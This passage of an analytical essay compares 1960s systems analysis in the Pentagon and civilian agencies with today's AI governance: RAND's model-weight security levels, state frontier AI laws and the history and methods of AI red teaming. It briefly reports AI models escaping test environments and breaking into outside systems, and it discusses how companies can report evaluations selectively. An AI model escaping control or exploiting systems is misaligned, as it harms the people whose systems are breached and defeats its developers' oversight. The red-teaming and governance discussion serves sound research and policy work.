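Rittel and Webber's idea of a wicked problem fits the California crime study well. Aerojet-General had to recommend a program before anyone had settled whether the state wanted fewer arrests, fewer victims or better prospects for young men. But Rittel and Webber counted nearly all public policy questions as wicked, including where to put a freeway or how to adjust a tax rate, so the idea can't explain why some agencies did better than others. It doesn't separate defense from civilian policy either, because deterrence has no final test, and Wohlstetter's understanding of the air-base problem changed while he worked on it.

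The police project is harder for them to explain. Matching patrol cars to the hourly pattern of calls is among the tamest civilian problems, yet the new schedules failed. The distinction between wicked and tame problems is more useful within military and civilian work than between them. In both fields, analysts did well on tame problems, such as submarine searches and classroom space in St. Louis, and badly on wicked ones, such as strategy in Vietnam and crime in California.

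Supporters of PPBS, Gorham among them, mostly blamed poor execution. Novick (1971), in *Program Analysis Revisited*, called the recruitment and training of analysts the largest problem, and insisted that exercises on imaginary problems could not replace work on real ones. He also observed that managers ask for analytical studies only in a crisis, so an agency with more analysts might still have had nobody who wanted their results.

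The rushed start clearly did harm. If it was the main cause of failure, an agency that adopted the system later, without a government-wide deadline, should have done much better. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, did so decades later. *NOAA's Resurrection of Program Budgeting* reports clearer goals and better communication between divisions, but also that the system took a great deal of time, that some people considered it harmful to the agency's scientific mission, and that it had so far had little effect on who got the money. One agency can't settle the matter, but NOAA's results were roughly the same as those of the 1960s, even without the rush.

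### Six conditions that favored Defense

None of these explanations is enough alone. Together with the cases, they suggest that six conditions helped systems analysis in the Pentagon: a client able to act, an agreed objective, a usable proxy measure, tolerance for large margins of error, trained analysts with a body of theory, and few affected people with the standing or experience to contest the result.

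McNamara wanted analysis and had the legal authority to use it. The 1969 agency surveys found that support from the agency head most distinguished the agencies that made progress. In New York, O'Hagan wanted changes in the fire department, but senior police officials did not want them in theirs. HUD lacked the necessary authority in Model Cities, where it had to coordinate other departments without any power over their money.

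A strong client can also misuse analysis. Schlesinger expected officials to examine proposals they disliked more closely than those they favored. He mentioned a rumor that the Pentagon's research office judged a technology's readiness more generously when the office wanted the contract. He couldn't confirm this, but said it would not surprise him.

The military services agreed only loosely on an objective. The Air Force and Navy fought over bombers and submarines, but both accepted that the country needed a force able to survive an attack and retaliate. The officials who created Community Action agreed even less about its purpose. Schlesinger used wilderness as an example of a conflict that analysis can hide. Planners usually looked for the best mix of timber, grazing and recreation on public land. But a wilderness stops being one if people use it for other things, so planners who start by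 looking for an efficient mix have already decided against preserving it.

An official duty to pursue two aims may not make an agency's staff agree on them. The Forest Service had to provide both timber and recreation, but professional foresters ran it, and some regarded visitors from the towns as a nuisance. Schlesinger thought it had probably spent too much on timber as a result. He added that the Forest Service was interested in growing trees rather than producing boards, though spending a little on more efficient sawmills might have been better than spending a lot on growing more trees.

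People who disagree about an objective will usually also disagree about any proxy measure for it. The Pentagon could count surviving missiles, and most people accepted that more surviving missiles meant a stronger deterrent, up to a point. Some civilian programs had usable measures too. White complained that critics of analysis wrote as though the government dealt only with mental health, education and feelings of self-worth, when it also dealt with housing, transport, banking and farming, where prices reveal much of what people want.

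White's own example shows how fragile such measures can be. Head Start, an antipoverty program for young children, had many aims, including better health and help for parents. The Westinghouse Learning Corporation evaluated it mainly by lasting changes in the children's learning and motivation, and critics attacked the study's methods. According to White, the same critics had not objected when a few earlier studies used the same measures and found lasting gains. He took this as evidence that their real objection was to the result. He may well have been right, but a proxy can't settle an argument if people accept it only when they like the answer.

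Without a good measure of benefits, analysts can also end up favoring the cheapest option. They can state most costs in money, but the benefits may be numerous and hard to compare. Schlesinger warned that a cost-benefit analysis could then become a crude comparison of costs, with too little attention to what the more expensive option would achieve.

How much error an analysis can tolerate depends partly on how much the options differ. Suppose an analyst estimates that one option is four times as cost-effective as another, and that this ratio could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The option is still at least twice as good. If its estimated advantage is only 30 percent, the same error could make it the worse choice, since the true ratio could be as low as 0.65. Schlesinger wrote that McNamara had made his great savings by removing obvious waste, for which rough figures were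 enough. He thought such waste was easier to get at in the armed services than in civilian programs, and that analysis would become less productive once it was gone.

The Pentagon could also tolerate error because nobody could observe it. No nuclear war took place to show whether hardening missiles was the better choice. When a city closes a fire company, however, the next fire can show whether that was a mistake, and a family notices at once if a formula wrongly cuts its welfare payment. Some of the method's good reputation in Defense therefore came from the lack of a test. Analysts' figures looked much worse when they could be checked against a real war, as with the estimates of rice destroyed in Vietnam.

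The Pentagon also had trained analysts who could draw on more than a decade of research. Schlesinger called this a store of capital that most civilian programs lacked, and in some areas nobody had formulated the problems. Basic facts were missing too. When Mayor Lindsay testified in the Senate about New York's finances, no one could establish whether the city received closer to half a billion or a billion dollars a year in federal money. More staff would have helped only partly, because agencies that feared cuts had good reason to hide some data and distort much of the rest.

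The record of the agencies that built dams is the best evidence that analytical technique was not enough. Congress had long required them to justify their projects by comparing costs and benefits, so they had far more practice than the offices set up in 1965. In planning a dam at Marble Canyon in Arizona, the Bureau of Reclamation assumed that the power plant would run at an average of 80 percent of capacity, but later lowered this to 50 percent. If the plant's costs stayed the same, each unit of electricity would cost 1.6 times as much. The electricity might also have sold for more, because the bureau now planned to use the plant as backup for other sources, but Schlesinger reported that nobody made the bureau redo the estimate. Congress left the dam out of a 1968 law after a public campaign to protect the Grand Canyon.

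Schlesinger found a similar weakness in a proposal by the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to keep running three plants that the military no longer needed. The commission suggested enriching uranium in the 1960s for power reactors that would use it about fifteen years later. Money invested at 5 percent a year doubles in that time (1.05¹⁵ is about 2.1), so enriching the uranium early would pay off only if the work later cost more than twice as much. Yet the commission expected electricity, a main part of the cost, to become cheaper. Its staff could certainly do this calculation, but they had a reason not to, and the people reviewing the proposal had to be willing to challenge them.

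The last condition concerns the people affected by the policies being analyzed. According to a well-known story, Enthoven told a general that they had both fought the same number of nuclear wars. Experience gave officers little advantage in arguments about nuclear war, and ordinary citizens had even less to say about how many missiles would survive. But teachers, patients and tenants had direct experience of the programs that civilian analysts studied, and many belonged to unions or other groups that could block a change.

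### Which conditions mattered most?

A few of the cases can be compared on all six conditions. The ratings are rough, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

| Case | Client able to act | Agreed objective | Usable proxy | Room for error | Trained analysts | Few able to contest | Did officials act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas bomber bases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
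| St. Louis classrooms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York fire closures | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Evening shift for firefighters | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Police patrol schedules | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Barely |
| California crime study | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

We can learn little about which condition mattered by comparing the bomber bases with the crime study, because the bomber bases had every condition in their favor and the crime study had none. We can learn much more from the two fire proposals, which came from the same institute and went to the same department. By most technical standards the evening shift was the better proposal, but it affected firefighters whose union could stop it. The city instead carried out the closures, which affected neighborhoods whose residents sued and lost.

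Officials were therefore most likely to use an analysis when they had a client's authority and few people could effectively oppose them. These conditions overlap, because an official's ability to act depends partly on whether anyone can stop him, but they are not identical. Senior police officials showed no interest in the new schedules even before the union defeated them in court, so a lack of opposition would probably not have been enough there.

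An agreed objective and a sound proxy did more to determine whether officials were right to use a study than whether they used it. New York closed fire companies even though both were in doubt. Trained analysts seem to have been necessary for good work in defense or civilian policy, but the Bureau of Reclamation was experienced in cost-benefit analysis and still produced a doubtful case for its dam. Tolerance for error is the hardest condition to judge because it often meant that mistakes stayed hidden.

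This ranking rests on only a handful of cases, and people wrote about most of them because they were unusually successful or controversial. It fits Schlesinger's forecast better than Rittel and Webber's argument, since power explains more of the differences between cases than the type of problem does. It also suggests that the Pentagon's freedom from outside challenge had drawbacks as well as benefits. Residents of the South Bronx were well placed to notice how often their nearest engine was already out at another fire, but the city could close fire companies there without convincing them that its assumptions were correct.

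## How did security methods reach AI governance, and how similar is the situation to 1965?

Security methods spread gradually to the AI industry as people moved between security work, research institutes and AI companies. Nobody ordered the industry to adopt them, whereas Johnson ordered the civilian agencies to adopt PPBS. Several companies wrote their own safety policies, and governments later began to require such policies by law. RAND also helped spread the methods, though it played a smaller part than in the 1960s.

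### RAND and the people who moved

Jason Matheny became RAND's chief executive in 2022. He had run the research agency of the American intelligence services, founded a center for security and new technology at Georgetown University, and led technology and security policy in President Biden's White House. Schneider interviewed him after his first year at RAND in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. Matheny said that colleagues who worked on AI and biosecurity felt the urgency of RAND's early days, when some staff turned down pensions because they expected to die in a nuclear war before they retired. He also described a relationship with clients that Albert Wohlstetter would have recognized, in which the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results, but RAND persuades the sponsor to ask a better question perhaps a third of the time.

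Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their red teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York later used the same threshold in their laws.

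RAND's most direct contribution was a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The report listed 38 ways to attack them and defined five security levels, each by the attacker it should stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
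| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

The analysts reason as the bomber-base study did, starting with what a capable enemy could do and working back to the defenses. This method suits the problem well because theft involves a deliberate adversary. But the levels don't determine how much protection a given model needs. That depends on the harm a thief could do with it, and someone has to judge how much harm is acceptable. A company that settles for level 3 has in effect accepted that a foreign intelligence service could probably take its model.

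RAND was also more careful about borrowing than the Budget Bureau had been in 1965, when the bureau told all agencies to copy the Pentagon without first asking which of them resembled it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concluded that an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model.

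In the 1960s RAND's analysts moved into the Pentagon and the Budget Bureau, taking their expertise to the officials who would use it. Today much of that expertise goes to AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, shows that five of its thirteen writers had changed jobs by the time it came out. One had joined Anthropic, and another had joined the California office that receives incident reports under the law the report discusses. One of the report's advisers had gone to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge and are no evidence of bad faith, but they make it harder to find experts who have no ties to the companies whose models they assess.

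### The institutes change their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) quotes the department's description of the new center as "pro-innovation, pro-science". The American name doesn't mention security, but the department's main examples of risk for the center were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so the two institutes moved in a similar direction.

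A month after the British change, Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, argued that people were helping to make AI a security matter by predicting that it would become one. Established developers could use close ties with government to keep out new competitors, defense firms could win contracts, and safety advocates could hope to be heard by Republicans who had little interest in regulating a consumer product. Everyone else then adjusted to the expected change, and Leicht joked about the rush to rename the safety institute. He pointed out that military involvement was still small. Even when Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses.

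Leicht makes a good case that these groups stood to gain, but people can gain from a prediction and still be right. Ziosi reports that by late 2026 AI models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, so talk alone did not create these problems.

### Company policies become law

Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 on the safeguards it would add as its models became more capable, and other developers followed. These policies became known as frontier safety frameworks, meaning a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Three American states and the European Union have now built rules around them:

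| Rules | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published framework, registration, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Published framework, incident reports, yearly independent audits from 2028 | Law since July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
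| EU code of practice | Framework for models that pose systemic risks | Voluntary; in use since 2025 |

California's law, SB 53, followed a failed attempt to pass a stronger one. Governor Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a different approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires developers to disclose how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify", a phrase that Ronald Reagan made famous in arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. The comparison makes SB 53 sound stricter than it is, because each company writes its own limits, whereas American inspectors checked Soviet missiles against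 limits that both governments had agreed on.

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November the state attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

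New York defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must happen in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the definition and adds that losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model's escape from a test may therefore go unreported if nobody is hurt, although such near misses would give regulators evidence of the danger before it causes harm.

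California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, Pho reported in September in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. In November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing during and after training, and have the power to shut a model down in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These are still only proposals, but Newsom has signed two related bills, on independent organizations that assess AI systems (SB 813) and on a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)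 recommends starting with mandatory transparency instead, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Developers can follow the European code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the act's original timetable let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. The code's signatories also agree to describe how they intend their models to behave (GovAI, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

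All three state laws could still lose much of their force. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The technology companies had lost this fight in the Senate and in Connecticut by late November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that their trade group is still pressing Congress for a single national rulebook.

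### The six conditions in 2026

The conditions that helped systems analysis in the Pentagon give a rough way to compare the two transfers:

| Condition | Pentagon, 1961 | Civilian agencies, 1965 | AI governance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client able to act | Yes | Seldom | Several, with different aims |
| Agreed objective | Loosely | Seldom | Mostly, for mass casualties |
| Usable proxy | Partly | Sometimes | Partly |
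| Room for error | Yes | Little | Little for daily use, unknown for disasters |
| Trained analysts | Yes | Few | Yes, but many work for developers |
| Few able to contest | Yes | No | No |

AI developers resemble the Pentagon most strongly in facing real opponents, a similarity the table leaves out. A thief who wants a model's weights will look for the least defended of the 38 routes that RAND identified, whereas a job-training program has no enemy studying its defenses. Methods built for opponents who adapt are therefore probably more useful in AI than they were in most civilian agencies.

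The worst outcomes are also beyond experience, as nuclear war was. There is no record of epidemics started with an AI system's help, so nobody can use past cases to estimate how often they will happen. That makes analysis hard to avoid, but also hard to check. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer's safeguards have held against serious attackers or no serious attacker has tried them. AI does produce smaller failures to learn from, however. Newsom's office referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. McNamara's analysts never had evidence like that about nuclear war.

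The client's position is much less favorable. A developer's chief executive can delay a model because of a bad test result, and in that narrow sense is as strong a client as McNamara. But the chief executive also has to sell the model, and the company often designs the test. Abdu and Jacobs point out that companies use the same evaluations to advertise their products, propose ways of governing them, and argue for or against regulation. Experts agree so little on which evaluation suits which purpose that a company can choose the ones that make its model look good.

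The choice of test can determine whether a company reports a danger. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and there are ten reasonable tests for it, each with an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the tests err independently, the chance that all ten detect the ability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A company that runs all ten and publishes only the most reassuring result will report no danger about 89 percent of the time. Real tests tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure. To prevent such selective reporting, either someone other than the company has to choose the test, or the company has to publish every result.

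Governments are also clients, but so far they mostly receive documents. California can read a company's framework and seek fines if the company violates it, but it can't yet order a model off the market. The federal government and the states also want different things, a problem similar to one HUD had in Model Cities.

People agree more about the objective of AI governance than they did about the objective of the War on Poverty. Hardly anyone defends a model that helps to kill fifty people, and the three states have passed broadly similar laws. People agree much less about lesser harms, and about how much useful technology to give up to reduce a large risk slightly.

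The laws use computing power and revenue as proxies to decide which companies they cover. Both are easy to count, but computing power will become a worse guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If better methods halve the computing needed each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take an eighth of that in three years, well below the legal threshold, and have the same abilities. Test scores are also weak proxies. Abdu and Jacobs recall the headlines when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but passing the exam doesn't show that a model can practice law.

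AI has many more trained analysts than the civilian agencies had in 1965, but no settled theory to match RAND's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of airplanes and cars, and he asked for money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs read his testimony as a case for delaying regulation and putting industry's experts at the center. Their suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei's company would benefit from both, but he may still be right about the science. Ziosi also wants California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

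People who don't do the analysis still have plenty to say about AI, as teachers and tenants did about the programs of the 1960s. Hundreds of millions of them use it and know when it gives them bad advice or upsets their children. They know much less about whether it could help someone make a weapon, so there they are closer to the citizens who had no say about missiles. The best-organized opposition comes from the companies whose models are being tested. New York's firefighters' union could block a new shift but had no say in how RAND modeled response times, whereas an AI company can lobby against a rule and also supply most of the evidence about whether the rule is necessary.

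The timing is better than it was in 1965. The large developers already had frameworks when SB 53 required them, whereas most federal agencies in 1965 had to invent their program structures in a hurry. The states are also starting a year apart, so New York and Illinois can learn from California's mistakes. The federal agencies had no such chance to learn from one another. A federal law that overrode the state laws would end that advantage, unless Congress learned from California first.

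AI governance therefore has problems much like the Pentagon's, but its politics are closer to those of the civilian agencies. In the 1960s, whether officials used a study depended more on politics than on technique. If that is also true of AI, better tests alone will not make anyone act on the results.

### Too little rigor or too much security?

Some of the methods now used on AI come from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers worry about failures as well as attacks. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that developers adopted the vocabulary of these fields without their discipline. They call this "safety revisionism". In their view, the problem with AI governance is that it resembles defense and nuclear engineering too little.

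The account starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial reactors. Starr held that society has to decide how much risk to accept before engineers can show that a machine is safe enough. For nuclear power, he suggested a limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people and a design target of one for every 100 million. In a population of ten million, the limit would allow 1,000 deaths a year, and the target would allow one every ten years.

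Engineers can turn a figure of this kind into a specification. Suppose a fault in a chemical plant would kill someone once a year if nothing stopped it, and the public will accept one such death in 5,000 years. The protective system may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it has to act, a failure rate of 0.02 percent. That rate falls in the third of the four standard levels for such systems, which covers 0.01 to 0.1 percent. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that this system meets this target in this setting. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

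Khlaaf and West find little of this in the developers' frameworks. Google DeepMind's, for instance, used a safety case to help set the target, although a safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target already set. Other frameworks promised that a model would not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but did not define the term or give a probability. In Starr's view, a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and West conclude that AI companies have taken over the decision about how much risk to accept, which belongs to the public.

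New York's law partly resolves the complaint about definitions, since fifty deaths is a clear figure. But Khlaaf and West are right that it sets no acceptable probability for such a disaster, which is a serious gap. Two developers could each estimate that their model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one in a year, and one could release its model while the other held its model back. Both could publish a framework that explains the decision.

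Their history is somewhat too favorable to nuclear power, though. Starr, who proposed the limits, had spent years in the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its safety goals only in the 1980s, about 25 years after the first American power reactor opened. They also describe dangerous capabilities as largely speculative, a view that was already debatable in 2025 and is much harder to defend now that models have broken into outside systems.

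Their remedy also implicitly assumes that failures happen by chance. This is reasonable for a valve, but a thief who finds a flaw that appears once in 5,000 attempts can make 5,000 attempts, or share the trick with others. Safety engineering also needs a specific use in a specific setting, and a general-purpose model has neither. Khlaaf and West take this as a reason to keep such models out of weapons and other critical systems until they pass the usual tests. The argument is very strong for software that picks targets, but no one could list every setting for a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to legal advice.

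The opposite worry is that AI governance has copied security work too closely. Security agencies expect an enemy, keep secrets and answer to a few officials. Leicht warned that if AI becomes their responsibility, the government can dismiss outside experts for not knowing the secret facts, and can make decisions about risks and benefits out of public view. There are already some signs of this. Britain's institute dropped bias from its work when it took up security, and New York has exempted companies' incident reports from its public records law. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report may describe a flaw that others could exploit, but a complete exemption also covers information that would only embarrass the company.

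These two diagnoses are compatible, because the agencies of the 1960s made both mistakes. They copied the Pentagon's documents without its research, which is the kind of failure Khlaaf and West describe. They also copied the Pentagon's assumption that one person at the top could choose among programs, which more research would not have made true.

Which mistake matters more depends on the risk. Theft of model weights fits the security approach well, so any weakness probably comes from poor execution, and stricter testing should help. When a chatbot gives a lonely teenager harmful advice, there is no attacker, so a more rigorous search for attackers would miss the problem. Both criticisms apply to the disasters that New York's law describes. The state has not decided how likely a disaster must be before a developer has to hold back a model, and residents, who bear the risk, have no right to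 read the incident reports that would help them judge it.

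## What does red teaming take for granted?

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order left the main questions open: which failures the testing should catch, who besides the developer should take part, and whether red teaming is enough on its own. Soldiers and computer-security specialists had already spent decades on similar questions. Their experience suggests that red teaming works best when there is a real opponent to imitate, the testers can recognize a failure, and the system's owner fixes what they find.

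### From war games to tiger teams

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to those pieces. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American exercises. Both may be right, since officers who already used red for the enemy would have had no reason to change it in the Cold War. The American military was using the term by the 1960s, and RAND ran some of the simulations in which a red team played the Soviet side.

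Other accounts of red teaming's origin are weaker. The Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood, did a similar job, but red teaming did not develop from that office. Much of the story of the Israeli "tenth man", who has to disagree when everyone else agrees, comes from the film *World War Z*, though after the surprise attack of 1973 Israel did create an intelligence unit to challenge accepted views.

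An exercise can reach the right answer without changing anything, as when players in a classified Pentagon war game concluded in February 1962 that American intervention in Vietnam would not succeed. Later military doctrine tried at least to protect the red team's judgment. A doctrine note quoted in FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* recommends keeping the team "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, so that the same pressures don't shape both groups' conclusions.

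Computer security took up the idea in the 1960s, when time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, which meant a user might reach someone else's secret files. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that RAND tried to get around the controls of early time-sharing systems on the government's behalf. In 1972 an Air Force panel found that such teams, known as "tiger teams," had succeeded whenever they tried. The panel thought patching the holes would be expensive and probably futile.

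At about the same time, two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell (1974), tested Multics, a system that a Pentagon computer center hoped to use for both secret and top-secret work. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, they reported ways around its controls, though they considered its design much better than its competitors'. They warned that a tiger team can show that flaws exist but "cannot prove their non-existence". The panel's solution was to put the security controls in a small core of software that could be proved correct. The market later undercut efforts to build systems to that standard.

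Nobody can write a complete definition of a harmful answer, let alone prove that a large model will never give one. AI developers therefore depend on red teaming, a kind of testing that the Air Force's own experts had judged insufficient.

### How an AI exercise works

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It first sets the scope by deciding which version to test, whether to leave the safety filters on, and whether to test the whole product or only the model. It then chooses a threat model, which might describe someone trying to obtain a dangerous drug. Feffer and colleagues want the company to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what would count as a successful exercise. Otherwise it can treat almost any result as good news.

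Next the company picks its testers. Feffer and colleagues studied public accounts of six early exercises, on systems that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They found three kinds of team:

| Testers | Time and access | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Six to seven months in two exercises; sometimes a model without safeguards | The choice of experts affects which risks they examine |
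| Crowdworkers and visitors to events | About 30 to 50 minutes per task; ordinary access | They concentrate on failures that are easy to produce |
| Other language models | As much as the computing budget allows; usually full access to the model | The programs that score the answers recognize only some kinds of offense |

The testers try to make the chatbot fail and record each attempt, and then people or programs score the answers. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. A model with a rate of 2 percent isn't necessarily safer than a rival with a rate of 4 percent, because its testers may have tried weaker attacks or had less time. Members of the computer red team at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, say in the lab's *Keep telling yourself* that they want "not to keep score, but to keep good data."

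The company then retrains the model, adds a filter or removes a feature, and the testers should repeat their attempts to see whether the change worked. Finally, the company decides what to publish. The organizers of three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful behavior, and one group released 38,961 attacks for others to use. Nobody published the full cost, so outsiders can't easily tell what a similar test would require.

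### Failures without an attacker

Red teams look for what an opponent could make a system do, but AI also fails people who are not trying to break it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. One described a model's bad answers to an ordinary question, whether long phone use would affect a person's eyesight. In English, the model replied that the damage was inevitable and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on.

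Such failures can matter more than attacks even if they are far rarer, because most uses are ordinary. In this hypothetical example, a chatbot handles 100 million uses a day, and one in 10,000 is a skilled attack:

| Kind of use | Uses a day | Failure rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacks | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Ordinary questions | 99,990,000 | 0.001% | About 1,000 |

An attack is 5,000 times as likely to succeed as an ordinary question is to go wrong, yet ordinary questions cause two-thirds of the failures. A red team that measured the 5 percent perfectly would still miss most failures. The attacks could still be the greater danger, because helping someone with a weapon can do far more harm than giving a rude answer about eyesight. The company needs to count both kinds of failure and judge how serious they are.

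Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested only single questions and answers, so they could not see harm that builds up over a conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which certain models became 71 percent more vulnerable after five exchanges in English. Their interviewees also tended to test for a generic user, although an answer harmless to most adults may be dangerous for a teenager.

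Majumdar and colleagues think that most AI red teaming starts too late, when there is already a model to attack and the company has decided what to build and for whom. They want red teams to begin at the planning stage, by asking whether the problem needs AI and whom the product might harm, and to continue until the company retires the system. Albert Wohlstetter did something similar when he questioned the Air Force's request for the cheapest overseas bases. The proposal is sensible but untested, and a company that has promised its investors a product has much less reason than the Air Force had to welcome such questions.

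### Who can tell that an answer is harmful?

Success is often harder to judge in AI red teaming than in a burglary, where reaching the vault plainly counts. The people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were unsure whether to count song lyrics as a copyright violation, or advice about smoking cannabis as harmful when the law varies by country. One removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known test set because he disagreed with its makers' labels. Another pointed out that a frightening answer may be harmless because its instructions are wrong.

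All 22 interviewees had backgrounds in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside the field. That lack of outside expertise is a serious weakness when a red team has to judge whether a chemical recipe would work. But fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the study provides little evidence about the best-funded company teams. OpenAI, for instance, consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4, though Gillespie and colleagues note that most came from cybersecurity or trust and safety work, which deals with abuse on online platforms.

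Large exercises also produce more answers than people can read. One interviewee had run a competition with more than two million chats. Testers therefore use programs, often other language models, to decide which answers are harmful, and a small error rate can badly distort the result. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers are harmful. A program that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones will flag 900 harmful answers and 4,950 harmless ones. The measured failure rate is then 5.9 percent instead of 1 percent, and only about one flagged answer in seven is harmful. If the program makes different mistakes with two models, it may rank the models in the wrong order.

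Researchers have also concentrated on harms that people dispute. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers by whether people broadly agree that the behavior studied is harmful. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with disputed harms, such as hateful or violent content, and 19 only with agreed ones, such as revealing private data. Fourteen covered both and two covered neither. They think this focus takes attention away from failures that nobody would defend. But their dividing line is debatable, because whether an answer does harm often depends on who asked for it and what else they could find. They put fraudulent emails among the outputs that are never acceptable, but a company might want some to train its staff. They treat bomb-making instructions as disputed partly because similar information is already public.

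### What happens to the findings

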